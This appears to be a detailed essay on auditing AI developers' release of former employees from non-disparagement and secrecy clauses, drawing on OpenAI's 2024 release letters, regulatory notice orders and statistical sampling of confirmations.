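The secrecy clause almost immediately caused a problem for someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017. They wanted to say publicly that the company had released them from the non-disparagement clause, but realised they were still barred from revealing that the clause had existed. They asked human resources for permission to disclose it and got it. In their comment, they wondered whether others were staying silent for the same reason.

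A duty to keep the agreement secret hinders auditors as well as the people who signed, because former staff who cannot mention the agreement cannot safely confirm that the company has released them from it. A company should therefore end this duty in the first letter, before anyone asks recipients what they received.

Employees also have a separate duty to protect the company's confidential information, and a company has a legitimate interest in keeping part of that duty in force. But paragraph 12 defined confidential information to include "policies", "staffing", "practices" and even "philosophies". A researcher released from the non-disparagement clause could criticise what OpenAI had published, yet might breach paragraph 12 by revealing that it had cut the staff of a safety team. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements deterred criticism more than non-disparagement clauses did, because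 they cover anything an employee saw inside the company. She also mentioned the informal power that laboratories have over people who want to work with them, which no letter can waive.

Under the General Release, the employee also gave up any money from claims that a government agency pursued on their behalf. This waiver may not cover SEC whistleblower awards, but a thorough letter would confirm that former staff can accept them.

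### "Unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual"

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI said publicly it would release former employees from non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other.

In the standard General Release, only the employee promises not to disparage anyone, although the opening refers to "mutual covenants". Someone who signed the standard form should therefore fall outside the exception.

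The people it covered were probably few, and senior enough that their criticism would carry unusual weight. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Hilton guessed that they were the people who had left to found Anthropic, a rival AI company, and perhaps a handful of other former senior staff. Kelsey Piper, the journalist whose reporting in *Vox* exposed the agreements, wrote that they included Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and likely Anthropic's leaders.

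OpenAI could also release people who signed mutual non-disparagement agreements. There is a fair argument for treating them differently, since they may have negotiated the arrangement and may want to keep the company's promise not to criticise them. OpenAI could give up its right to their silence while remaining bound by its promise to them, or it could let each of them choose whether to end both promises.

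The exception for mutual clauses may also preserve the clauses most likely to hold up in court. A comment on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that OpenAI's standard clause was unenforceable, partly because contract law generally requires a promise in return for a new term. A mutual clause contains such a promise. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law, so the argument is only a rough guide, though its general principle is sound.

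People whose agreements were non-standard but not mutual are in a less certain position. OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting those who had signed "a standard exit agreement". The public statement would cover someone who had negotiated different wording but received no promise in return, though OpenAI might not contact them.

### OpenAI's later answer

Hilton thought most of the dispute was moot once OpenAI had retracted the contract. He accepted that some legal ambiguity and other ways to retaliate might remain, but was optimistic that the company would deal with them.

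Five US senators raised both points that summer in *Letter to OpenAI*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. They asked whether the company would refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements, and asked it to remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as a power to stop them from selling their equity. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported that OpenAI pledged not to enforce the agreements, again except for mutual ones. On equity, OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested units and added that it had updated its "relevant documents". This addressed cancellation, although the senators had asked about sales. An auditor would want to check whether the updated documents included the Aestas contracts.

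### Questions to ask of any release letter

A letter that avoided these problems could be short. It could read: "OpenAI OpCo and Aestas Management Company permanently release you from paragraphs 10 and 14 of your General Release, and from any similar promise in any other agreement with us. This takes effect today, needs no reply and binds our successors. You may show this letter and the agreement to anyone." The letter would still need a sentence on equity and another on what remains confidential.

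An auditor can ask these questions about any release letter. The right-hand column applies them to OpenAI's, using the wording that recipients and reporters quoted.

| Question | OpenAI's letter of May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Does it end the obligation or only state an intention? | It depends on the version. |
| Does it cover every clause that could punish criticism? | It covers non-disparagement and non-solicitation. The promise not to interfere is doubtful. |
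| May the recipient reveal the old agreement and the letter? | Not clearly. OpenAI gave permission to at least one person who asked. |
| Has every company with rights over the recipient joined in? | "OpenAI" made the promises. Whether they bind Aestas is uncertain. |
| Would it bind a buyer or successor? | A release should. A statement of intention would not. |
| Does it take effect without a signature or new terms? | Apparently yes. |
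| Whom does it leave out, and can they tell? | People with mutual clauses, who can check their own contracts. People with other non-standard terms may be unsure. |
| Does it protect what the recipient has already earned? | It protects vested units from cancellation, but does not guarantee the right to sell them. |
| Does it explain what must stay confidential? | Not in the quoted passages. The contract's own definition is very broad. |

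## Tracing notices from the list of signatories to delivery

A former employee who never receives her release letter does not know that she may speak. She may also still be bound, since a release takes effect on delivery under section 284 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the company wrote to everyone who signed, which delivery records cannot show, and whether the letters arrived.

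### One notice, from the list to the doorstep

Suppose an engineer left an AI developer in March 2022 after signing an exit agreement with a lifetime non-disparagement clause. Two years later the company decides to release everyone who signed.

First, the signatory's name has to be on the list. A useful entry also gives the date and version of her agreement and the location of the signed copy, so an auditor can confirm that she signed it and that the company sent her the right version of the notice.

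The company then needs a way to reach her. Her personnel file contains a private email address and the address of a flat she rented in 2022. The list should show where each came from and when someone last checked it, because people move often. The Federal Judicial Center is the research and education agency of the US federal courts. Its *Judges' Class Action Notice and Claims Process Checklist and Plain Language Guide* (2010) puts the share of people who move each year at 14 to 17%. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the postal addresses in two-year-old files are wrong.

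Suppose a company emails the notice to a former employee who has closed her email account. The company's mail system records the time, address and text of the message, and automatically records that it bounced. A returned letter is recorded only if someone in the post room logs it, so a company that throws returned envelopes away will seem to have a perfect delivery rate.

For its second attempt, the company checks the postal service's change-of-address records, finds her new flat and sends a letter that needs a signature. Someone, possibly a flatmate, signs for it on 14 May. The final entry should give the date, the method and the name of the person who signed, because an auditor can't check an entry that just reads "notified".

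An auditor can pick 30 names at random from the list and follow each through these records. If the auditor can't trace several of them through to delivery, the company's totals are unreliable.

### Sent, delivered, opened and read

"Sent" means that the company handed the message to a mail system or the post office. It is evidence of effort and nothing more.

An email is usually called "delivered" when the recipient's mail server accepts it, though it may then go to a spam folder or an account that nobody has checked for years. Many reports use an even weaker test and count every notice that did not come back as delivered.

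"Opened" usually means that a tiny image in the email loaded. Apple's mail program can load images before the user opens the message, and other programs block them, so the count of opened emails can be too high or too low. A read receipt is better evidence, but many people decline to send one.

"Read" is a claim that only direct confirmation from the engineer can support.

A company that has both a postal and an email address for a signatory should send the notice to both, because post and email fail in different ways. The Federal Judicial Center advised in 2010 that post is generally more effective, because forwarding services follow people who move and spam causes genuine emails to go unread. But a young engineer today may well keep an email address longer than a home address.

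### What other notice duties require

Several American authorities have set rules for how employers must tell people that an old contract term no longer binds them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell staff that their noncompete clauses were void. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has imposed similar duties on individual companies. Its *Decision and Order* of November 2025 required the pet cremation company Gateway Services to write to its staff, and its *Decision and Order* of June 2026 required the same of Rollins, a pest-control company.

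The closest parallel to an AI developer's exit agreement comes from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects employees' right to act together over working conditions. In *Prime Communications, LP and Spencer D. Smith* (2026), the Board found that a telecommunications retailer's severance agreements contained unlawfully broad non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, also provide examples of how to notify people, because courts must notify those whose rights a settlement would affect.

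| Duty | People owed a notice | Method | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California noncompete law | Current staff, and former staff employed after 1 January 2022 | Individual letter to the last known postal address and the email address | 14 February 2024 | None specified |
| FTC, Gateway | Current staff, contractors and people who left in the previous year | Named letter by post with return receipt, or email with a read receipt or, failing that, proof of delivery | 45 days | List of recipients with proof of service |
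| FTC, Rollins | The same, but going back two years | The same | 60 days | The same |
| NLRB, Prime Communications | All former employees who signed | In writing, no method named | 14 days | Sworn certification |
| US class actions | Everyone the parties can reasonably identify | Individual notice, often with advertising | The court sets it | Figures on how many people the notice reached |

California's rule sensibly requires notice by both post and email, but it accepts the last known address, so an employer could comply while posting the letter to a flat the engineer moved out of in 2022. The Federal Judicial Center warns judges to watch for this problem, and tells them to expect updated addresses before the mailing and a second mailing when letters come back. California's law also didn't require notice to people who had left their jobs before 2022.

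The FTC's orders are the strictest about proof. Gateway's reports must let the FTC determine "independently" whether the company has complied, and "conclusory statements" are not enough. However, both orders let the company serve the notice electronically "as described" in an earlier paragraph. That paragraph requires a receipt, but a company in a hurry might read the provision as permission to count emails sent rather than receipts. Gateway's first report was due 15 days before its deadline for the letters, so the FTC might not have had a complete list until the second report, at six months.

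The orders require notices only to former staff who left within the previous one or two years. Gateway's noncompetes lasted one year after an employee left, according to the FTC (2025), and Rollins's typically lasted two, so people who had left earlier were mostly free already. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that imposed a lifetime ban on criticism would need to notify everyone who ever signed it, because a two-year window would miss people who are still bound.

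Prime Communications relied on a written assurance to the NLRB's regional office that the clauses in the agreement of Spencer Smith, the former analyst who brought the case, were "no longer in effect". The judge found that nobody at the company had told Smith. He had received a legal filing that mentioned the assurance, but the judge ruled that this was not "individualized notice". By that standard, an AI developer that makes a promise to a regulator, a senator or a newspaper has not notified the people who signed its agreements.

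The NLRB ordered Prime to write to every former employee who had signed, and to post a notice at its offices for 60 days. Former staff would not see the posted notice, and Prime had to mail copies of it to people who had worked there since November 2019 only if the company had closed the site. A paper on the Board's remedies from OnLabor (2015) similarly says that the Board generally orders a mailing, at the employer's expense, when a posted notice would not reach the affected employees. Two of the three members who decided the Prime case said they would be open to reconsidering the precedent behind it, so this duty may not last.

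The only numerical benchmark comes from class actions. The Federal Judicial Center says that a notice campaign can often reach between 70 and 95% of a class, and that the median for a set of approved plans was 87%. "Reach" here includes people who only had the chance to see an advertisement. The organisers of a class action may not know who bought a product, but an employer has the names of the people it made sign contracts, so it should do better than 87%. It should also not count people who might have seen a news story about the release.

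### Looking for people who are not on the list

The FTC's reports list the people who received the notice but, like the exhibits companies send to the SEC, do not show whom the company failed to notify.

The headline number in a case is also an unreliable guide to how many notices are due. The FTC announced that the Rollins order would stop the company enforcing noncompetes against more than 18,000 employees. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2026) gives the same figure for Rollins's US workforce. The figure therefore probably leaves out people who had already left, though the order covers those who left in the previous two years. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, notifying them would add about 3,600 letters.

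An auditor tests a list by matching it against other records in both directions. Checking that each person in the other records is on the list finds people the company missed. The auditor then looks for the signed agreement of each person on the list, which finds duplicates and people who never signed. These extra entries don't harm the people concerned, but they inflate the number of successful deliveries.

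Four records are particularly useful:

- **Payroll leavers.** This shows everyone the company paid as an employee and then stopped paying. Not all of them signed an exit agreement, so the auditor has to check which did. If the deterrent clause is in the contract that people sign on joining, nearly every name belongs on the list.
- **The equity register.** People who hold shares may have signed a deterrent clause in a share agreement, even if their exit papers contain none. Baker McKenzie's *Don't miss California's new noncompete notice requirement*, a law firm's alert, told employers to review equity award agreements as well as employment contracts. The auditor needs the register's history, since a current copy omits anyone who has sold.
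- **The e-signature archive.** Companies that use an electronic signing service can search every document sent through it, whatever the signer's job. The search should look for the words of the clause, because titles vary. It will miss paper agreements and anything an outside law firm sent from its own account.
- **Negotiated settlements.** The legal department often keeps these apart from personnel files. If it will not open them, it can still give the auditor a count and the wording of the relevant clauses, and the auditor can compare the count with settlement payments in the accounts.

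Contractors are easy to miss because an agency may pay them, which keeps them off the company's payroll. Both FTC orders expressly include third-party contractors. Overseas staff may be on a separate payroll run by a local subsidiary, so a search that starts at headquarters may miss them. A company that buys another takes over contracts written on forms its own staff have never seen, and some of the people who signed them will have left before the purchase.

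People whose agreements have unusual wording are harder still to find. Prime had at least four severance agreements with non-disparagement clauses, and their terms differed. Smith's barred him from contacting any Prime employee. Two others barred the signer from voluntarily helping any agency against the company, and three set a penalty of $5,000 for each breach. An auditor who searched for the ban on contacting employees would have found only Smith's agreement.

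A company can avoid part of this work by writing to all former staff whether or not they signed, as D. E. Shaw did. It still needs a full list of former staff, though, and contractors may not be on it.

### Four hundred signatories

Suppose 400 people signed an AI developer's deterrent clause before leaving, but nobody at the company knows the total. Human resources searches the US personnel system for former staff with the standard exit agreement, removes the duplicates and gets 350 names.

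The company emails the notice to all 350 signatories, and 42 emails bounce. It looks up new addresses for those 42 people and posts letters that need a signature. People sign for 35 of the letters, and the other 7 come back. The company has delivered notices to 343 of the 350 people, and it announces a delivery rate of 98%.

The auditor first checks the company's list against the US payroll and finds nobody to add. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the personnel system feeds the payroll, so a person missing from one will be missing from the other. The e-signature archive is a better test. It contains 240 signatories, 210 of whom are on the company's list. The other 30 are 14 contractors and 16 people from the London office.

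The auditor can use this result to estimate how many signatories are missing from the list. The list includes 210 of the 240 people in the archive, or 87.5%. If it includes the same share of all signatories, the total is 350 ÷ 0.875 = 400, so about 50 people are missing from the list, and about 20 of them are not in the archive either. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that people on the list are no more likely than others to be in the archive. In practice, someone who left in an unusual way tends to be missing from both, so the estimate will usually be too low.

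The auditor still has 20 people to find. The equity register lists 13 of them, employees of a start-up the company had bought, who signed on paper. The other 7, who negotiated settlements, are in the legal department's files.

| Final status | People | Share of the company's list | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered by the first email | 308 | 88% | 77% |
| Bounced, re-sent by post and delivered | 35 | 10% | 8.75% |
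| Bounced, re-sent by post and returned: unreachable | 7 | 2% | 1.75% |
| Never listed | 50 | – | 12.5% |
| Total | 400 | 350 people | 400 people |

The company can truthfully say that it delivered notices to 98% of the people on its list, but it reached only about 86% of the people who signed. More effort on delivery would barely raise the second figure, because 50 signatories were missing from the list. If the company had found the last seven people on the list, it would have announced 100% delivery while those 50 had still heard nothing. CBRE's notices had the same weakness on a larger scale, because CBRE did not send them to the earlier signers.

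The 50 are also not a random selection. The seven with negotiated settlements had probably been in a dispute with the company and may have more to report than most. If the notices missed an office or acquired team, everyone who worked on a particular system could be unaware that they are free to discuss it.

The 343 deliveries are also not all equally certain. For 308 of them, the evidence is that a mail server accepted a message. The company has signatures only from the other 35 people, whose email addresses had failed. An auditor who required proof that a person had handled the notice would count only those 35, plus anyone who had replied.

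### A real case of two percentages

A much larger mailing shows how easily the meaning of a delivery figure can change. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated copies of books. The settlement administrator collected contact details from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office, commercial data and web searches. It then wrote to 594,945 people and businesses who might have a claim.

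The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that 506,194 owners of the listed books, or 85%, were sent a notice that was not returned. It also reports that at least one such notice went out for 99.5% of the books. A book can have several owners, so the administrator could miss one of them and still count the book.

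Both figures are correct, but the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed that March, confused them. It correctly gave the 99.5% figure for books, then applied it to "potential Class Members" a few pages later. The court's final version fixed the mistake. Counting books makes some sense in a settlement that pays per book. Release letters have no equivalent unit, because each signatory made her own promise and a letter to a colleague does not notify her.

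The court's earlier opinion in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, limited the settlement to books on an agreed list. The owner of an unlisted book kept the right to sue over it, so she lost nothing if the list was incomplete. An employer repairing deterrent clauses has no such safeguard against omissions, because a former employee missing from its list is still bound, or at least still believes she is.

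Cost is not a good reason to limit the search for former employees. In the Anthropic case, the administrator's expenses, including claims handling, were about $15 million, or roughly $25 per potential claimant. Small mailings cost more per person, but even at ten times that rate, a company could trace and notify 400 former employees for $100,000.

The same District Court's *Post-Distribution Accounting Form* (2024), which lawyers complete after a settlement pays out, has separate lines for the number of class members and the number whose notice was not returned. An AI developer could publish the same two figures for its signatories, along with the number of names it found only by checking the list against other records.

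## Asking former staff what they received and understood

An auditor has to ask former employees whether they read the release letter and believe they may now speak, because a signed postal receipt shows only that somebody took the envelope. When a company claims to have $3 million in a bank account, a financial auditor routinely writes to the bank and gives its reply, called a confirmation, more weight than the company's own ledger. The same method works for release letters, though a former employee, unlike a bank, may be afraid to answer.

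### How a confirmation works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its current standard on confirmation, *AS 2310* (2023), covers audits of financial statements. It therefore doesn't bind anyone who checks release letters, but most of it is easy to adapt.

The central rule is that the auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the requests and receives the answers. A company that chose the names could pick people it is still friendly with. If it sent the requests, former staff would get a message from their old employer asking whether they feel free to criticise it. If the replies went through human resources, some might go missing, and former staff would write them knowing the company would read them.

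The company still supplies most of the addresses, so the auditor should check them independently. The PCAOB also lists signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a reply, such as a missing signature or an unfamiliar return address. But former staff often write from a newer address, so the auditor can ask them for a detail an impostor would be unlikely to know. An online survey is acceptable if the company cannot access it. The standard rules out any intermediary whose safeguards the company can override, which would include a survey account the company administers.

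Some exit agreements, including OpenAI's, forbid the signer to discuss their terms. The company should therefore give former staff written permission to talk to the auditor, a step with no equivalent in banking, and the auditor should enclose that permission with the request.

### Why silence proves little

An auditor can send former staff either a positive or a negative confirmation request. A positive request asks for a reply in every case ("Please tell us whether you received a letter"). A negative request asks for a reply only if the person disagrees ("Our records show that the company released you in May. Write to us if this is wrong").

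Negative requests, which ask people to reply only if they disagree, take little effort to send, but nearly everyone ignores them, and that silence looks like agreement. The PCAOB says that they generally yield significantly less evidence than positive requests and are never sufficient alone. It accepts them alongside other tests where, for example, the risk of error is low, the company's controls work, the items are small and similar, and the auditor has good reason to expect few objections.

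Release letters rarely meet those conditions. If the company sent its letter to a flat that a former engineer left in 2022, an auditor who uses the same address won't reach her either. She won't object, because she received neither letter, and the auditor will treat her silence as proof that she received the company's. Someone who did get the auditor's request but thinks the old clause still binds her also has a reason not to reply. So the people the auditor most needs to find are the most likely to stay silent.

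Positive requests can also lead people towards an answer. A form that reads "You received our letter of 14 May. Do you agree?" invites a quick yes. On a blank form, the recipient supplies the information by answering questions such as "Has the company written to you about your exit agreement? When?" The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but get fewer replies, because they take more effort. They are still worth using for release letters, since a person who can describe the letter has almost certainly seen it.

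### How many people to ask

An auditor can estimate how many people the company missed by asking a random sample of signatories. Let p be the share of signatories who never got the notice. If there are a great many signatories, the chance that n people picked at random all received it is about (1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor wants that chance to be small, so that a clean result would be surprising if p were high. The usual limit is 5%, which gives (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For p = 5%, the smallest sample that meets this limit is 59, since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. If all 59 people say that they received the notice, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the company missed fewer than 5% of signatories. The 95% means that if the company had missed 5% or more, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would come back clean.

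With only 400 signatories the auditor needs slightly fewer, because each person she picks leaves a smaller pool. Five percent of 400 is 20 people. The chance that a sample of 55 avoids all 20 is

(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (326/346) ≈ 0.048.

With 54 people it is 0.051, so at least 55 people are needed. The table gives the sample size needed for other limits, assuming everyone answers and nobody reports a miss.

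| Share missed that the auditor wants to rule out | Sample, very large population | Sample, 400 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 28 (rules out 40 or more misses) |
| 5% or more | 59 | 55 (20 or more) |
| 2% or more | 149 | 124 (8 or more) |
| 1% or more | 299 | 211 (4 or more) |

The auditor would have to ask all 400 former staff, not just a sample, to show that the company missed nobody. But one person who truthfully says "I never heard from them" is enough to disprove a claim that the company notified everyone. A single "no" among 59 answers also raises the upper limit on the share of people missed from 5% to about 8%.

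The auditor should complete the company's list before drawing a sample from it, because an incomplete list can leave out most of the people the notice did not reach. In the example of the 400 signatories, the notice did not reach 57 people, 50 of whom were missing from the company's list. A sample of 55 from all 400 would include about eight of the 57. A sample of 55 from the company's list of 350 would include about one, and roughly three times in ten it would include none.

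Emailing all 400 people would cost almost nothing, but following up with those who don't reply is expensive. An auditor with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more by pursuing a sample of 55 through several channels than by emailing all 400 once. At a company like Monolith, with 22 signatories, she should ask everyone.

### When people do not answer

If only 35 of the 55 people answer and all of them received the notice, the sample shrinks to 35 and the upper limit on the share missed rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/35), or about 8%. Among 400 signatories, the auditor can then rule out that 32 or more people were missed, instead of 20 or more.

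Even this weaker result holds only if the 20 people who did not reply resemble the 35 who did. Sending more requests would not remove this assumption. At the same response rate, 87 requests would bring in 55 answers, enough to restore the 5% limit if the assumption holds, but about 32 people would not reply, instead of 20, for the same unknown reasons.

Some former staff don't reply for harmless reasons, such as being busy or having lost interest in a job they left years ago. Others don't reply for reasons connected with what the auditor is measuring, such as an outdated address, a belief that the clause still applies, or shares that the company could stop them from selling. There can also be a bias in the opposite direction, because a former employee who is angry at being left out may answer at once.

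As a rough illustration, suppose the company missed 40 of its 400 signatories and the auditor contacts a random sample of 55. If the people it missed reply at the same 70% rate as everyone else, the chance that no one in the sample reports being missed is less than 2%. If only 20% of them reply, that chance rises to about a third. When every reply is a yes, the auditor can't tell from the replies which rate applies.

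*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees among the obstacles to outside reviews of whether AI developers follow their own safety policies. It also cites research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. The paper is discussing current employees. Former staff have less to lose in some ways, but the reviewer also has less contact with them and less chance to earn their trust.

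Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor follows up with people who don't reply, then looks for other evidence about each person who remains silent. For a release letter, this might be a delivery receipt the person signed or an email thanking human resources for the news. Such records can replace a missing answer about whether the letter arrived, but nothing in the company's files can show whether the person believed it.

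The standard also contains a test of whether the auditor can stop looking. She treats every unresolved case as an error, projects the result to the whole population and checks whether her conclusion would change. If 20 of 55 cases are unresolved, the projection is about 145 people out of 400, so she cannot stop. If she then finds signed receipts for 15 of the 20, the projection falls to about 36. That leaves much less doubt, but 36 is still too many for a company that says it told everyone.

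An auditor of release letters might reasonably accept purely oral answers, even though the standard counts them as no response, because some former staff will talk on the phone but won't put anything in writing. The auditor can report these answers separately.

### The public check on OpenAI's releases

In 2024, after OpenAI said it was releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms, outsiders with no access to the company's files tried to get something like a confirmation from them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compiled an incomplete list of former employees and estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. It invited anyone free of such terms to say so in a comment or an email, and offered to record the answers in a public spreadsheet.

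The name comes from the "warrant canary". Some companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete it if one arrives. In the OpenAI version, nobody had made a statement in advance, so it relied on people who were free to speak doing so, and the silence of others would then be noticeable.

The post counted only five people, about 1% of the possible signatories, who had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the terms. Seven had said that the terms did not apply to them, in some cases because they had refused to sign or OpenAI had never asked them to. The post concluded that OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone.

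The journalist Kelsey Piper disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees had talked to her before the releases, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed the same. She had heard from nobody who was still bound, apart from people with mutual clauses, and thought anyone who was would probably have contacted her anonymously. She added that most people who received the email had not immediately commented in public.

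Piper's evidence is better than the spreadsheet's, though neither came from a random sample. Even if her first six contacts had been chosen at random, six answers with no misses would rule out only a miss rate above about 39%. Her contacts were also unusual in being willing to talk to a journalist. But she argued persuasively that they had nothing in common that OpenAI could have used to single them out for release, and that a large failure would have been hard to keep secret. The public count is low mostly because of how much the post required of people.

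Jacob Hilton, whom OpenAI had released, suggested several reasons why former staff stayed quiet. Some legal doubt remained, and OpenAI had other ways to retaliate. Some people were still deciding what to say. Most did not want to be publicly associated with a controversy, and most did not want to criticise their former employer anyway. Only the legal doubt is relevant to whether the release worked. At least one person had also hesitated because the agreement itself was secret.

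Piper's private enquiries also found that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, although OpenAI reliably released those who wrote to human resources and asked. An auditor should therefore divide the sample by the date of the agreement. If the early signers are a small group, a sample drawn from the whole list could contain only two or three of them.

Publishing the post did correct some errors. An early version of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, and named several in senior posts. Three of those named reported that they had never signed, and the authors removed them. Silence from the rest remained ambiguous. It surprised the authors, who thought people whose jobs involved judging AI companies would want to clear the matter up. Hilton replied that people in such jobs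 have an extra reason to avoid criticising a company in public, because they need to look impartial.

People's memories are another source of error. Hilton thought that some signatories might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause. Beth Barnes of METR signed the agreement but assumed at the time that it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Someone who made that assumption could honestly tell an auditor that no clause had restricted them. The auditor should compare each answer with the signed contract before counting it.

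### Whether a notice changes what people believe

A former employee can confirm that she received the letter and still act as if the clause binds her. No published experiment has tested release letters for non-disparagement clauses. The closest evidence concerns noncompetes. It suggests that messages change behaviour, but that telling people about the law has limited effect.

In the survey by Starr and colleagues, workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who did move were more likely to join a firm that did not compete with their old one. This was true even in states that do not enforce noncompetes, where workers seem to have been obeying the clauses anyway. If firms with noncompetes had more contented staff, that could explain why fewer left, but those who did leave would have no obvious reason to avoid competitors.

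Part of the explanation is that employees overestimate what courts will enforce. Prescott and Starr found that this mistake probably leads them to pass up better jobs and to think their employer is more likely to sue. Employees who were told the truth about their own clause still seemed to consider it when deciding about a new job. The researchers measured only what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a real offer.

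Telling former staff in a release letter that "the clause was never enforceable" is therefore a weak message, even when it is true and they believe it. They may still fear the cost of a lawsuit they would win, or dislike breaking a promise. Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, but that having signed probably had, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Legal advice that a contract is void doesn't help someone with this motive, but a release does, because speaking out would no longer break their word.

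The strongest evidence that a release changes conduct comes from Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with freelance recruiters, because the researchers chose the released workers at random and tracked real applications. But the 20% rise in applications to a competitor does not measure how many of the released workers understood their position.

The same experiment is a reason to doubt that people read what companies send them. Many recruiters barely looked at the page with the noncompete. Those who skipped that page and signed still earned 14% less from the two firms than they would have without the noncompete, largely because they turned down the competitor.

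The habits of skimming contracts, overestimating what courts will enforce and responding to a reminder probably carry over to agreements that restrict speech, but the sizes of the effects do not. A worker who ignores a noncompete gets a job and a salary, whereas a researcher who criticises a former employer usually gains nothing personally, so even a slight fear of a lawsuit may be enough to stop her. That would make a non-disparagement clause a stronger deterrent than a noncompete. But confidentiality duties, friendships and shares also discourage criticism, and they remain after a release, so removing one clause may change less than it did for the recruiters. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

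The firm's exit reminder made recruiters with noncompetes less likely to join a competitor, and an auditor's letter that quotes the old clause could similarly deter people, particularly those who never got the release. The auditor can reduce this risk by describing the agreement in general terms. Once the replies are in, she can, with the company's authority, send a copy of the release letter to everyone in the sample. This informs anyone who missed the first letter without revealing to the company who they were.

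### Five questions to ask

The questions should reveal what a person knows without teaching her the answer. "Do you understand that you are now free to speak?" fails, because it contains the answer and makes "no" sound foolish. "Do you still feel silenced?" pushes the other way. These five avoid both problems, for a company that released its former staff in May 2024:

1. Since May 2024, has the company contacted you about any agreement you signed with it? If so, how, and roughly when?
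2. What did you take the message to mean? Please use your own words.
3. Which of these could you do without the company's permission: (a) report a suspected crime to a government agency; (b) tell a friend that you signed an exit agreement; (c) publish an opinion that criticises the company's safety work; (d) publish an unreleased test result that you saw at work?
4. If you published a critical opinion tomorrow, what do you think the company would do, if anything?
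5. Does anything other than that agreement affect what you would say publicly about the company? You need not say what it is.

Question 3 comes after the first two because its list gives hints about what a release might cover. An online form can stop people from going back to change their first two answers.

After a full release that leaves ordinary confidentiality in place, the correct answer to question 3 is (a), (b) and (c). Including (d) helps identify people who tick everything without thinking and people who wrongly believe that the release ended all their duties. The second mistake could get someone sued, so the company and the former employee would both benefit from finding it. A person who leaves out (a) has a different misunderstanding, since she could report a crime even before the release.

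Question 4 asks for a prediction, so it has no correct answer. A former employee may know that she is free to criticise the company and still expect it to block her next share sale. Question 5 separates the effect of the clause from other reasons for staying silent, so that the auditor does not wrongly blame the release letter.

The auditor should report the answers to each question separately, because a single "confirmation rate" would hide the differences. Suppose that 35 of 55 people reply, all 35 received the letter, and 28 know that they may publish criticism. The letter reached everyone who replied, but a fifth of them do not know its main message. Counting the 20 people who did not reply, between 28 and 48 of the 55 know it, or 51 to 87%. If most of the seven who answered wrongly wrote, in reply to question 2, that the company "does not plan to enforce" the clause, the letter probably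 described the company's intentions when it should have stated that former staff are released from the clause, and the company should send a clearer one.

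## Whether old templates have really gone out of use

If a company sends out release letters while one of its offices still uses the old form, more people will sign that form and not receive a letter. This can happen by accident, because large employers have many forms (CBRE had about 300 to review) and different people manage them. In several SEC cases, a company corrected one document and kept using another.

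### How an old clause survives a revision

Employers often have several versions of the same agreement. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) describes at least seven kinds of document that the investment firm gave its staff. An employee who resigned and had no noncompete received only an exit letter. An employee the firm dismissed had to sign a termination agreement and a separate release to collect deferred pay. Managing directors had also signed supplements that made part of their profit share depend on the release.

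OpenAI promised in May 2024 to remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork", but Vox had obtained three versions of its exit documents. When one former employee refused to sign the first papers he received, OpenAI sent him a second set, which threatened to exclude him from future share sales rather than to cancel his units. A promise about standard paperwork might not cover papers like the second set.

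Sometimes separate departments control the forms. Brink's, which transports cash, had two US legal departments, each with its own outside lawyers. In January 2017 the lawyers in Virginia added whistleblower protection to the executives' severance template and sent a copy to their colleagues in Texas. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), the Texas lawyers used the new wording in several lawsuit settlements but left it out of the confidentiality agreement for new staff until April 2019. Brink's hired 2,000 to 3,000 people a year in its US division, and nearly all of them signed that agreement. At that rate, roughly 4,500 to 6,750 people signed the old form after the Texas lawyers had received the better wording.

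A record that an employer reviewed or revised a form is poor evidence that it removed the restrictive clause, and a revision can even make the form worse. In April 2015, a week after an outside lawyer recommended protective wording, the Texas department added a $75,000 charge for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The oil and gas company SandRidge reviewed its separation agreements several times after the SEC rule took effect and still kept the restrictive language, according to the SEC's *Company Settles Charges in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* (2016).

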